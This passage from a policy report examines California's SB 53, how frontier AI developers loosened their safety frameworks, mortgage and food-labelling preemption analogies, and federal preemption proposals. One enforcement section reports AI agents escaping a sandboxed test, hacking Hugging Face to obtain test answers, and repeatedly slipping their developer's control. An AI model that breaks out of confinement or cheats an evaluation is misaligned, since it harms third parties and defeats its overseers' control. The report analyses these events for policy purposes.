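The findings on wording matter more for SB 53, because a state cannot easily prove that a company broke a vague promise. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. All of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure it. Several judged their risks against their competitors' risks, so one developer's lower standard could justify another's. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

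A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The bill was meant to let companies design their own safety practices while the state gathered evidence and checked their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in their Carnegie report, and list how much detail to require among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

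### How developers have revised their promises

Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one version of their framework. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 statements in which a developer commits to a practice, however weakly. Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

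Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Sometimes the developer named a topic without describing the change. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 it dropped the number and the dates, and in its announcement it said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu classes this change as partially announced.

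The study's strict measure treats partially announced changes as undisclosed, and its lenient measure does not. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 of these entirely and partially announced another 134:

- strict measure: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent undisclosed
- lenient measure: 118 / 392 = 30 percent undisclosed

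The other four revisions were all by xAI, which has never published an account of what it changed.

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75 percent of them, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. OpenAI, for example, had promised to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models. The April 2025 version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. On the strict measure, developers failed to disclose 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings.

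The 75 percent figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 revision. With them included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes. Developers have therefore added promises about as fast as they have loosened old ones, though major and minor promises count equally in these figures.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on the strict measure. On the lenient measure, the shares are 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers mentioned most weakenings somewhere, but often too generally for a reader to identify them. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new measures.

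Claude, an AI model, first classified all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 individually. Three repeat runs differed from the results on 249 commitments, so Zhu reread those and had new instances of Claude code them again without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu was the only person who coded any commitments, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied.

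The models' codes matched closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partially. The two sample coders scored 0.59 and 0.60 against the study's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Rechecking lowered the strict figure only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient one from 53 to 30 percent. The finding that most material changes lack a clear announcement is therefore fairly secure, but the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on the distinction between full and partial announcements, where the codes matched least.

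SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification, but revisions made since it took effect are no clearer. On the strict measure, the undisclosed share was 60 percent in the three pre-2026 revisions that came with an account of the changes, and 67 percent in the five since. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 to 72 percent. There are too few revisions to infer much about the law's effect from either difference.

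Zhu thinks the law should require developers to provide a list of every material change and its direction instead of a justification, which explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. Anthropic comes closest to this, having published marked-up copies for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not clearly described. But Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, in February 2026.

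### Anthropic's compliance document and xAI's short framework

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework with SB 53 in mind. The section on revisions follows the law's wording almost exactly, including the 30-day deadline, and adds a promise to publish a changelog. By July 2026 Anthropic had published four versions, changing the risk thresholds in March, June and July. The changelog gives reasons for the changes, such as "evolving threat models", but not whether the thresholds became stricter or looser. Readers cannot check, because Anthropic removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document.

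Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy alongside its new compliance document but loosened it in February 2026. It had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the security then in place. The revised policy commits it to delay only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic explained this change publicly but did not explain what had happened to its plans for security audits, which had called for independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits and tests by well-known outside experts. The nearest equivalent is now in the compliance document, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". If California treats that document as the framework it can enforce under SB 53, Anthropic has replaced a detailed voluntary promise with a vaguer but enforceable one.

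xAI's framework is much shorter on detail. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it "barebones" and thinks xAI complies with SB 53 by describing its practices in cursory and general terms. In his view, California has no realistic way to make xAI as open as its competitors. He still thinks the law's light touch is a good thing overall, and regards empty frameworks as its price.

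xAI's promises improved just before SB 53 took effect and then got worse. In the December 2025 revision, xAI added five commitments, strengthened three and weakened one. In June 2026 it weakened or removed 24, strengthened ten and added ten. It had previously promised to release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The June version replaced this number with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

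That revision raises a legal question because SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change, and Zhu found none. xAI might have published one that Zhu missed, and Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law. California has announced no action over the revision. The state could settle this more easily than most disputes about frameworks, since it would only have to ask xAI where the justification is.

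### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards the company had not put in place. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

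Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), objected that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He is right that this requires little of a company, but an ambiguous framework makes it hard to show that a company has not complied.

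The law's incident reporting faced its first major test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some safety filters to test the models' hacking abilities and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

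A deputy director of California's emergency services office told an Assembly hearing in August that the office had decided the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the law also did not cover several similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A spokesperson for the office said the law was never meant to make every AI company's cybersecurity incidents reportable. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

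*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the break-in may fall outside all three state laws, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth, deception by a model, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them attack another company. But Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, since it caused little financial damage and no injuries. They also point out that a state can't decide whether an incident meets these conditions without details that the report is supposed to provide.

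Nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports California has received. Developers submit them confidentially, and the first public summary is not due until 2027. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the summary to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the two companies involved. Outside investigators later published more, but OpenAI chose what they could see, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

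Wiener believes SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in, and Calvin thinks its audits could have helped prevent one. Both campaigned for the bill, and neither can know how it would have worked because it never took effect.

California acted on the break-in mostly through older laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. He sued the company on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, which are both generally applicable, but not SB 53.

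The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

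The incidents also made stricter state rules more likely. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California has not announced any fines under SB 53.

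### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer can promise either "eight weeks of outside testing before every release" or "appropriate testing". It estimates a 20 percent chance that competition will make it break the specific promise in a given year, and a 50 percent chance that California would then find out and impose the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine under the specific promise is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year. Under the vague promise it is almost zero, because the state would struggle to prove that the developer broke it.

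The incentive to replace a specific promise with a vague one is weak at current fines, since the expected fine of $100,000 is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A developer would keep the specific promise in its framework if customers' trust in it were worth more than that. Higher fines alone would strengthen the incentive. At the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for later violations, the expected fine for the specific promise rises to $300,000, while the vague promise still carries none.

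Minimum standards for a framework's content would weaken this incentive, because a vague framework could then break the law too. Bullock notes that the federal draft of June 2026 would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for frameworks. New York's law gives the state's financial regulator some power to make rules, but he doubts that the regulator could use it as effectively against Californian software companies.

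A similar problem affects reporting on the risks of models that developers use only internally. Every quarter, developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information to disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements, a company has a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all.

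The frameworks give only limited evidence that SB 53 made promises vaguer. In the clearest cases since the law took effect, xAI dropped its honesty threshold and Anthropic shortened its wording on security checks. But many promises were vague before any state could fine a developer for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues recorded phrases such as "as appropriate" in 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its "2x" threshold a week before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI last revised the framework behind the Midas dispute in April 2025, so its ambiguity was not a response to the law either.

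Competition could explain much of the loosening. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind added a similar consideration in September 2025. When Anthropic loosened its pause commitment, it wrote that it wanted commitments it could meet "in the current environment".

Zhu's figures do not distinguish between these causes. Zhu counts a promise as weaker whether the developer made it vaguer or openly lowered the standard, and the share counted as weaker did not rise after SB 53 took effect. A better test would measure vagueness directly and compare developers that face fines with similar developers that do not.

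Developers also have a reason to be vague that is unrelated to SB 53. In its complaint, California cites OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing as evidence that the company misled people. If OpenAI had promised less, the state would have had fewer statements to cite. Developers would therefore still have some incentive to be vague if SB 53 were overridden.

### How much of the change came from the states

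California's SB 53 did not lead developers to create the frameworks, and both it and the EU's code of practice contributed to later changes. The EU code took effect five months before SB 53 and imposed similar duties. Developers that sign it must keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

The documents' wording gives some clues about which rule a company was following. The 30-day deadline in Anthropic's compliance document comes from California law. But the document also sorts dangers into four categories of "systemic risk", the EU's term, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover one of them, harmful manipulation. Zhu presents the document's changelog as going beyond the California statute, but the EU code already requires a changelog with each update. xAI's June 2026 revision also uses the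 phrase "systemic risk". Both companies seem to have written for California and EU regulators at once.

The timing of the December 2025 frameworks is the strongest sign of California's influence. Anthropic and xAI published them in the last two weeks before SB 53 took effect, although the EU's requirements had applied since August. Without SB 53, the companies might have published similar frameworks later to satisfy the EU, so SB 53 may have affected the date more than the content.

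SB 53 also requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the EU code requires developers to give them to the AI Office. Developers had already published their frameworks voluntarily, but the law now prevents large developers from quietly withdrawing them. The Midas Project used OpenAI's published framework to compare the company's promises with its conduct, and SB 53 gave the group a law to cite. The comparison has caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but it has not led to any known fine so far.

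None of this shows that developers became more careful. The frameworks record what companies promised, and OpenAI's agents escaped while both SB 53 and the EU code were in effect. The figure of more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's testing came from Bonta's investigation, and no incident report under SB 53 had made it public.

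## What companies did when state rules were lifted: mortgages and food labels

SB 53 is still in force, so nobody can yet see what AI developers would do without it. The best-measured comparable case is mortgage lending. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks from state laws against abusive loans. Their competitors still had to obey the laws, and economists have since compared the two groups loan by loan.

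### How national banks escaped state lending laws

Subprime mortgages are loans to borrowers with weak credit, who pay more because they are more likely to default. This lending grew by roughly 25 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, according to *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* by the OCC economist Whalen (2004). A 1994 federal law restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages, but its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans.

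North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. Engel and McCoy (2012), in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*, write that states and cities were acting where Congress had not, and that lenders who feared liability quickly organised against them. The state laws typically stopped lenders from charging exorbitant fees or ignoring whether a borrower could repay. Many also limited prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early. Borrowers who find their loan too expensive would normally refinance with another lender, but a large penalty makes that costly.

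Georgia's law, which took effect in October 2002, was among the strictest. It made investors who bought a loan liable for the original lender's violations, so a bank could not escape the risk by selling the loan. In August 2003 the OCC decided that the law did not apply to National City Bank, a national bank, or to its subsidiaries. In January 2004 it adopted a rule exempting every national bank from nearly all state laws on the terms of credit. Congress had not voted on the matter. The OCC relied on its existing powers and earlier court decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries*.

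Independent mortgage companies still had to follow state law. One of them, the large subprime lender New Century, warned investors in its annual report for 2004 that lenders owned by national banks might take market share from it because state laws no longer applied to those lenders.

### Comparing the freed banks with their competitors

House prices were rising fast in 2004, and lenders of all kinds were loosening their standards. Researchers who studied only national banks would therefore mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of the OCC's rule. Because the rule freed only some lenders from state lending laws, researchers can subtract the change among other lenders from the change among national banks. They can also check whether national banks behaved differently in states that had no lending law to override.

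Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, did both with data on more than 7 million mortgages that lenders had sold to private investors. The table shows the share of these loans with a prepayment penalty. "Before" runs from 2001 to January 2004, and "after" runs from then to the end of 2006.

| | National banks | Other lenders |
|---|---|---|
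| States with lending laws, before | 17.7 percent | 27.5 percent |
| States with lending laws, after | 26.3 percent | 33.2 percent |
| States without such laws, before | 33.2 percent | 36.7 percent |
| States without such laws, after | 37.5 percent | 43.1 percent |

In states with lending laws, the share rose by 8.6 percentage points at national banks, which the OCC's rule had exempted from those laws, and by 5.7 points at other lenders, a difference of 2.9 points. In states without such laws, the share rose by 2.1 points less at national banks than at other lenders. If national banks would also have lagged by 2.1 points in states with lending laws without the OCC's rule, the rule raised their use of penalties by about 5 points.

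These averages mix different places, borrowers and months. Di Maggio and colleagues' main estimate compares loans made in the same county in the same month. It adjusts for the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and other characteristics, and it allows for a separate trend among lenders under each regulator. By this method, the rule raised the freed banks' use of prepayment penalties by 14.2 percentage points compared with other lenders (the working paper's "about 14%" refers to percentage points). The increase was nearly half the average rate, since 31.6 percent of all the loans in this comparison had a penalty.

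The adjusted estimate is almost five times the raw difference of 2.9 points, so its size depends heavily on the statistical method. One likely reason for the gap is that the "before" period includes months when some of the state laws had not yet taken effect. The regression, which accounts for each law's date, suggests that national banks reduced their use of penalties by about 17 points more than other lenders did when a state law took effect, and reversed most of that difference once the OCC exempted them from those laws.

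The researchers got similar results from other checks. The estimate rose slightly, to 15 points, when they added states without lending laws as a further comparison, and stayed at 15 when they restricted that comparison to neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. It was 18 points when they paired each national bank loan with a similar loan from another lender in the same postcode and quarter. They also found no sign that the exempted banks had begun to diverge from other lenders before the rule.

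*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), the final version of the study, again finds a significant increase in prepayment penalties, this time compared with national banks in states that had no lending law. The direction of the effect is therefore well established, and 5 to 15 points is a reasonable range for its size.

### What else the freed banks changed

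Prepayment penalties at the freed banks also lasted about four months longer, where the average for all loans was eight months. The share of loans whose penalty period would have broken the state limits rose by about 10 percentage points. The share of interest-only loans, which state lending laws did not prohibit, fell by about 5 percentage points at the freed banks relative to other lenders. If the banks had simply become more willing to take risks in 2004, they would probably have offered more interest-only loans too.

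The evidence on other risky terms is weaker. In states with lending laws, national banks, now exempt from those laws, increased their use of adjustable interest rates by 11 points more than other lenders did. Their use of deferred amortisation, which lets borrowers put off repaying the debt, sometimes until a large final payment, rose by 4 points more. But national banks moved in the same direction in states with no law to override. After Di Maggio and colleagues subtracted that change, neither effect could be distinguished from zero.

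The same check greatly reduces the most striking finding about borrowers. After the rule, the average credit score of the freed banks' borrowers fell by 41 points relative to other lenders' borrowers, on a scale from 300 to 850. But it also fell by 37 points in states without lending laws, and the rule itself explains a drop of only about 8 points. The rule did lead the freed banks to lend more against each home, increasing their loans by 4 to 6 percentage points of the home's value.

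The banks may have responded partly because the loans became easier to sell. Credit rating agencies had required extra protection for investors when a package of mortgages might violate state law. After the OCC's rule removed that risk for national banks, they became about 5 percent more likely to sell their mortgages to investors, according to the working paper. A bank that sells a loan bears less of the loss if the borrower defaults.

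### How lower standards spread to lenders that were still bound

The freed banks made fewer than a tenth of the loans in the study from states with lending laws, so the rule would have had a limited effect on the market if no other lenders had changed their behaviour. But in counties where national banks had a large share of lending, their competitors also began to offer riskier loans.

Di Maggio and colleagues divided counties into thirds by the share of loans that national banks had made before the rule. In the top two thirds, the adjustable-rate share of loans made by national banks' competitors rose about 6 points more after 2004 in states with lending laws than in states without them. The difference was also 6 points for loans with deferred amortisation and nearly 5 for interest-only loans. In the bottom third, where national banks were less of a threat, the study found no significant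 increase in any of these. The competitors also did not significantly increase their use of prepayment penalties, which state law still restricted.

The competitors apparently obeyed the law and loosened the terms it did not restrict. According to the 2019 version, they used low introductory interest rates to draw borrowers into these more profitable loans. The law did not separate restricted from unrestricted terms as clearly as this account suggests, since Whalen lists balloon payments and growing loan balances among the practices that state laws targeted. But those restrictions applied only to loans above a certain cost, so a lender could often offer the same terms on a cheaper loan.

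If competitors copied the freed banks' adjustable-rate loans, subtracting the competitors' change would hide part of the rule's effect. That could help explain why the effect on these loans disappears in the stricter test. Prepayment penalties don't have this problem, because lenders still bound by state law hardly changed their use of them.

The finding on competition is less secure than the one on penalties. National banks were not spread across counties at random. They had larger shares in less populated places where builders could more easily add houses. The researchers matched counties on income, employment and credit scores and still found the effect, but the counties may differ in ways these data don't capture. In the working paper, competitors' new loans in the more exposed counties were also 3.5 percent more likely to default, or 5 percent for the complex ones, though these figures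 are probably percentage points too. The abstract of the 2019 version keeps the finding that competitors responded but doesn't mention defaults or a "race to the bottom".

Even with this spread, the OCC's rule accounted for a modest part of the problems in mortgage lending. In an August 2015 draft, Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that the rule's direct effect on national banks explains about 10 percent of the increase in risky loan features.

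### Whether the loans failed more often

A change in loan terms harms borrowers only if the loans turn out worse for them. In *The Preemption Effect*, a University of North Carolina study, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) followed about 1.1 million subprime and similar mortgages through the housing crash. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared defaults on loans from national banks with defaults on loans from independent mortgage companies, in states with and without lending laws.

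The clearest effect was on fixed-rate loans that refinanced an existing mortgage. Before the rule, the odds of default on such a loan from a national bank were 35 percent lower in a state with a lending law than in a state without one. After the rule, they were only 14 percent lower. The relative odds rose by about a third, from 0.65 to 0.86. For loans from independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey the state laws, the relative odds rose by about a tenth. Relative to that change, the odds for national banks rose by about 20 percent, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the override. About 12 percent of the fixed-rate refinance loans in their sample defaulted, and raising the odds of default by a fifth would increase that share to about 14 percent.

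For adjustable-rate refinance loans, the effect was close to zero. For loans to buy a home, national banks did no worse than the independent companies. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because state laws restricted refinancing more tightly than home purchases, so the override changed less for buyers. That is plausible for home purchases, but it doesn't explain the near-zero effect on adjustable-rate refinancing.

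A larger weakness is that the study includes only loans that were still active in December 2006, so it misses borrowers who had already lost their homes or paid off the debt. A loan made in 2002 had to stay active for more than four years to be counted, which probably makes the older loans look safer. Comparing two kinds of lender corrects for this only if the missing loans affected both equally.

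Even after the OCC's rule freed national banks from state lending laws, their loans defaulted less often than those of the independent companies. But the banks' lending did become riskier. In states with lending laws, 11 percent of their fixed-rate refinance loans had at least one risky feature before the rule, and 29 percent did in 2005 and 2006, according to the National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. Part of that increase came from the boom, which also pushed up risky lending at companies that the rule had not freed.

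### The case for the OCC's rule

National banks remained regulated under the OCC's rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), which included "supplemental anti-predatory lending standards". These standards barred banks from making a consumer loan based mainly on what the home would fetch in a foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. They also prohibited unfair and deceptive practices. The rule set a lighter federal standard for national banks and kept states from imposing stricter ones, but OCC examiners already inspected the banks regularly. Hawke (2004), the Comptroller of the Currency, stressed this close supervision when he defended the rule before the Senate banking committee.

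The OCC also argued that the state laws were numerous, complex and different from one another, which made them expensive to comply with. It expected banks to respond by charging more or refusing risky borrowers. The agency thought federal supervision already kept national banks from abusing their customers, so the state laws raised costs without protecting customers any further.

Whalen tested the argument about costs by looking at share prices. If the state laws were a heavy burden, national banks' shares should have risen when the OCC announced that it would override them. He studied 43 companies made up mainly of national banks and 75 mainly of state banks, from October 2002 to January 2004. He found no strong evidence that the national banks gained as a group. Smaller national banks that operated in several states gained more than large national banks or small ones in a single state,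 as one would expect if compliance burdens small companies most.

Share prices may understate the benefit. Investors knew little about how much subprime lending each bank did, and Congress or the courts might still have reversed the OCC. Whalen also notes that only 5 of the 183 companies on a 2002 government list of subprime lenders were commercial banks. But if the result is right, large banks gained little from avoiding compliance costs. That agrees with the earlier calculation for AI companies, in which avoiding paperwork was a small part of preemption's value.

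Whalen's finding of no significant harm to state banks is compatible with the later evidence that the freed banks' competitors felt pressure to respond. His study ended in January 2004, before anyone could see how the freed banks would lend. It also measured how investors expected profits to change, and the competitors may have protected their profits by making riskier loans.

The best argument for the rule is that it let more people borrow. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) compares counties in states with lending laws, setting those where national banks had the largest shares of lending against those where they had the smallest. It estimates that the rule raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. House prices grew faster, and employment in businesses that serve local customers rose by about 2 percent. Mortgage delinquencies fell by about 30 percent,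 because households in difficulty could borrow more.

After the crash, the same counties had steeper falls in house prices and local employment, and delinquencies rose by about as much as they had fallen before. A regulator who reviewed the rule in 2006 would have seen more lending, more jobs and fewer missed payments, and might reasonably have called it a success.

Prepayment penalties can also be defended on the grounds that, without them, borrowers whose credit improves will refinance elsewhere and leave the lender with the riskiest ones, so the lender has to charge everyone more. Some of the growth in penalties may therefore have allowed lenders to offer cheaper loans. Ding and colleagues' results on defaults are evidence against this defence for fixed-rate refinancing, but not for the other loans they studied.

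The override also came during a national housing boom with many causes. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *What drove the 2003–2006 house price boom and subsequent collapse?*, test seven proposed explanations. They find that easy credit, especially subprime lending and lenders with poor practices, predicts the rise and fall of local house prices much better than speculation does. This makes it more plausible that looser lending rules did damage, though the OCC's rule loosened credit in only part of the market.

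Congress partly reversed the OCC in 2010, too late to change how the loans made from 2004 to 2006 turned out. It narrowed the agency's power to override state consumer laws and made the banks' subsidiaries subject to those laws again.

### Vermont's labels for genetically modified food

Food companies reacted differently when Congress replaced Vermont's labelling law in 2016. The law, which took effect on 1 July that year, required most packaged foods made with genetically modified ingredients to carry a written disclosure. Vermont could fine a company up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. The industry had sued to block the law and asked Congress to override it, but a bill to do so failed in the Senate in March 2016.

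Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but several of the largest food companies chose to label their products nationwide rather than print special packages for the state or stop selling there. Campbell Soup said in January that it would do this and would support a compulsory national standard. Two days after the Senate vote, General Mills announced that it would also label nationwide because separate packages for one state would cost too much. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra soon made similar announcements.

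The weaker federal law, signed on 29 July, let companies disclose genetic modification with a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and set no fines. The Department of Agriculture took until December 2018 to write the detailed rules. These exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Companies did not have to comply until January 2022.

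For more than five years, food companies had no enforceable duty to label. Many packages still kept the wording that Vermont had required, and companies gradually replaced it with the federal term "bioengineered" as the new deadline approached. This shows that companies do not always abandon a practice as soon as the law requiring it ends. The evidence is much weaker than the mortgage data, because Vermont's law was in force too briefly and the national labels left few unaffected states to compare.

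A food company would have gained very little by removing the words from its packages. It had already paid to redesign them, and it knew that a federal disclosure rule was coming. A competitor that dropped its label could not have sold its soup for much less, and shoppers might have asked what it was hiding. By contrast, a mortgage lender could lose a customer the same day if it refused to match the terms of banks freed from state rules. Whether a company keeps a practice seems to depend more on what it would save or earn by dropping it than on whether it first adopted it under legal pressure.

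### What carries over to AI

The duties in today's frontier safety laws resemble Vermont's labeling requirement more than the mortgage laws. The state lending laws restricted specific profitable products, whereas SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not ban any product or delay any release. A developer that has already written a safety framework would save little by withdrawing it, and its customers and critics would notice. If Congress overrode these laws, developers would probably leave their frameworks on their websites.

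But a developer that does less of the testing its framework describes saves time and money on every release. The mortgage evidence suggests that companies take such gains once the law allows it, and that competitors then follow. In 2004 the competitors were still bound by state law, so they did not increase their use of prepayment penalties. If Congress overrode the state laws for all AI developers, those laws would no longer limit how far a careful developer could follow its rivals, and competition could lower its standards further. The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind already leave room for lowering standards in response to competitors.

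Mortgage lending had many lenders and millions of nearly identical products. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so they could more easily agree to keep their standards up. But each also has a large share of the market, and competitors of the banks freed from state rules changed their lending most in counties where those banks had large shares. We can't tell from the mortgage studies which effect would be stronger.

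The way the OCC exempted national banks from state rules also has no close parallel in AI. Some lenders could choose their rules by changing their legal status, and JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved from state to national supervision in 2004. AI developers cannot do this, because the frontier laws apply to them wherever they are based. A federal override would exempt all developers at once. Researchers would then have no companies still bound by state rules to use as a comparison, and would struggle to separate the effect of the override from other changes in the industry.

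Catastrophic harm is also much harder to measure than missed mortgage payments. Suppose an override doubled the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from about 99 to 98 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the override had been safe. Mortgage defaults were common enough to measure, but even they fell for the first few years.

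The mortgage studies cover banks that were freed from laws already binding them, so they don't test whether companies also relax when the threat of a future rule disappears. They are most relevant to stricter AI rules that states may adopt, such as a required period of testing before release. Such a rule would restrict something profitable, as the lending laws did, so developers would have much more reason to change their conduct if Congress lifted it than if Congress lifted today's rules.

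## How each form of federal preemption would change the incentive

If Congress overrode state AI laws, the effect on developers' caution would depend on the terms. Congress would have to decide which state laws to block, what federal duty to put in their place, how long the arrangement lasts, who enforces it and whether states may demand more. The proposals made since 2025 differ on all of these points, and some would give developers more reason to be careful while others would give them less.

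### The proposals compared

| Proposal | State laws it blocks | Federal duty in their place | How long | Who enforces the duty | May states demand more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | None | Ten years, later cut to five | Nobody | No |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens states with lawsuits and lost funds | None | Until a president or Congress ends it | Nobody | Yes, at their own risk |
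| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Three years | Federal and state attorneys general | Not on development |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Frontier safety rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | The same duties with yearly audits, plus emergency orders | No expiry date | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Not on those subjects |
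| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unclear | Duty of care, and a government power to block releases | No text published | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The three frontier laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluation of the largest developers | Unclear | Federal government | Not on catastrophic risk |

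Unlike the other forms of preemption, the executive order changes no state law. MeriTalk reports that five House Democrats have introduced a bill to repeal it. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states will require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

The FRONTIER Act imposes the most detailed duties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they increase with a developer's size. A developer must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a licensed outside evaluator to continuously assess whether its safeguards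 are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days at a time after a written finding. Ignoring such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Trahan published a revised version in November, but the July text is the one before the House committee.

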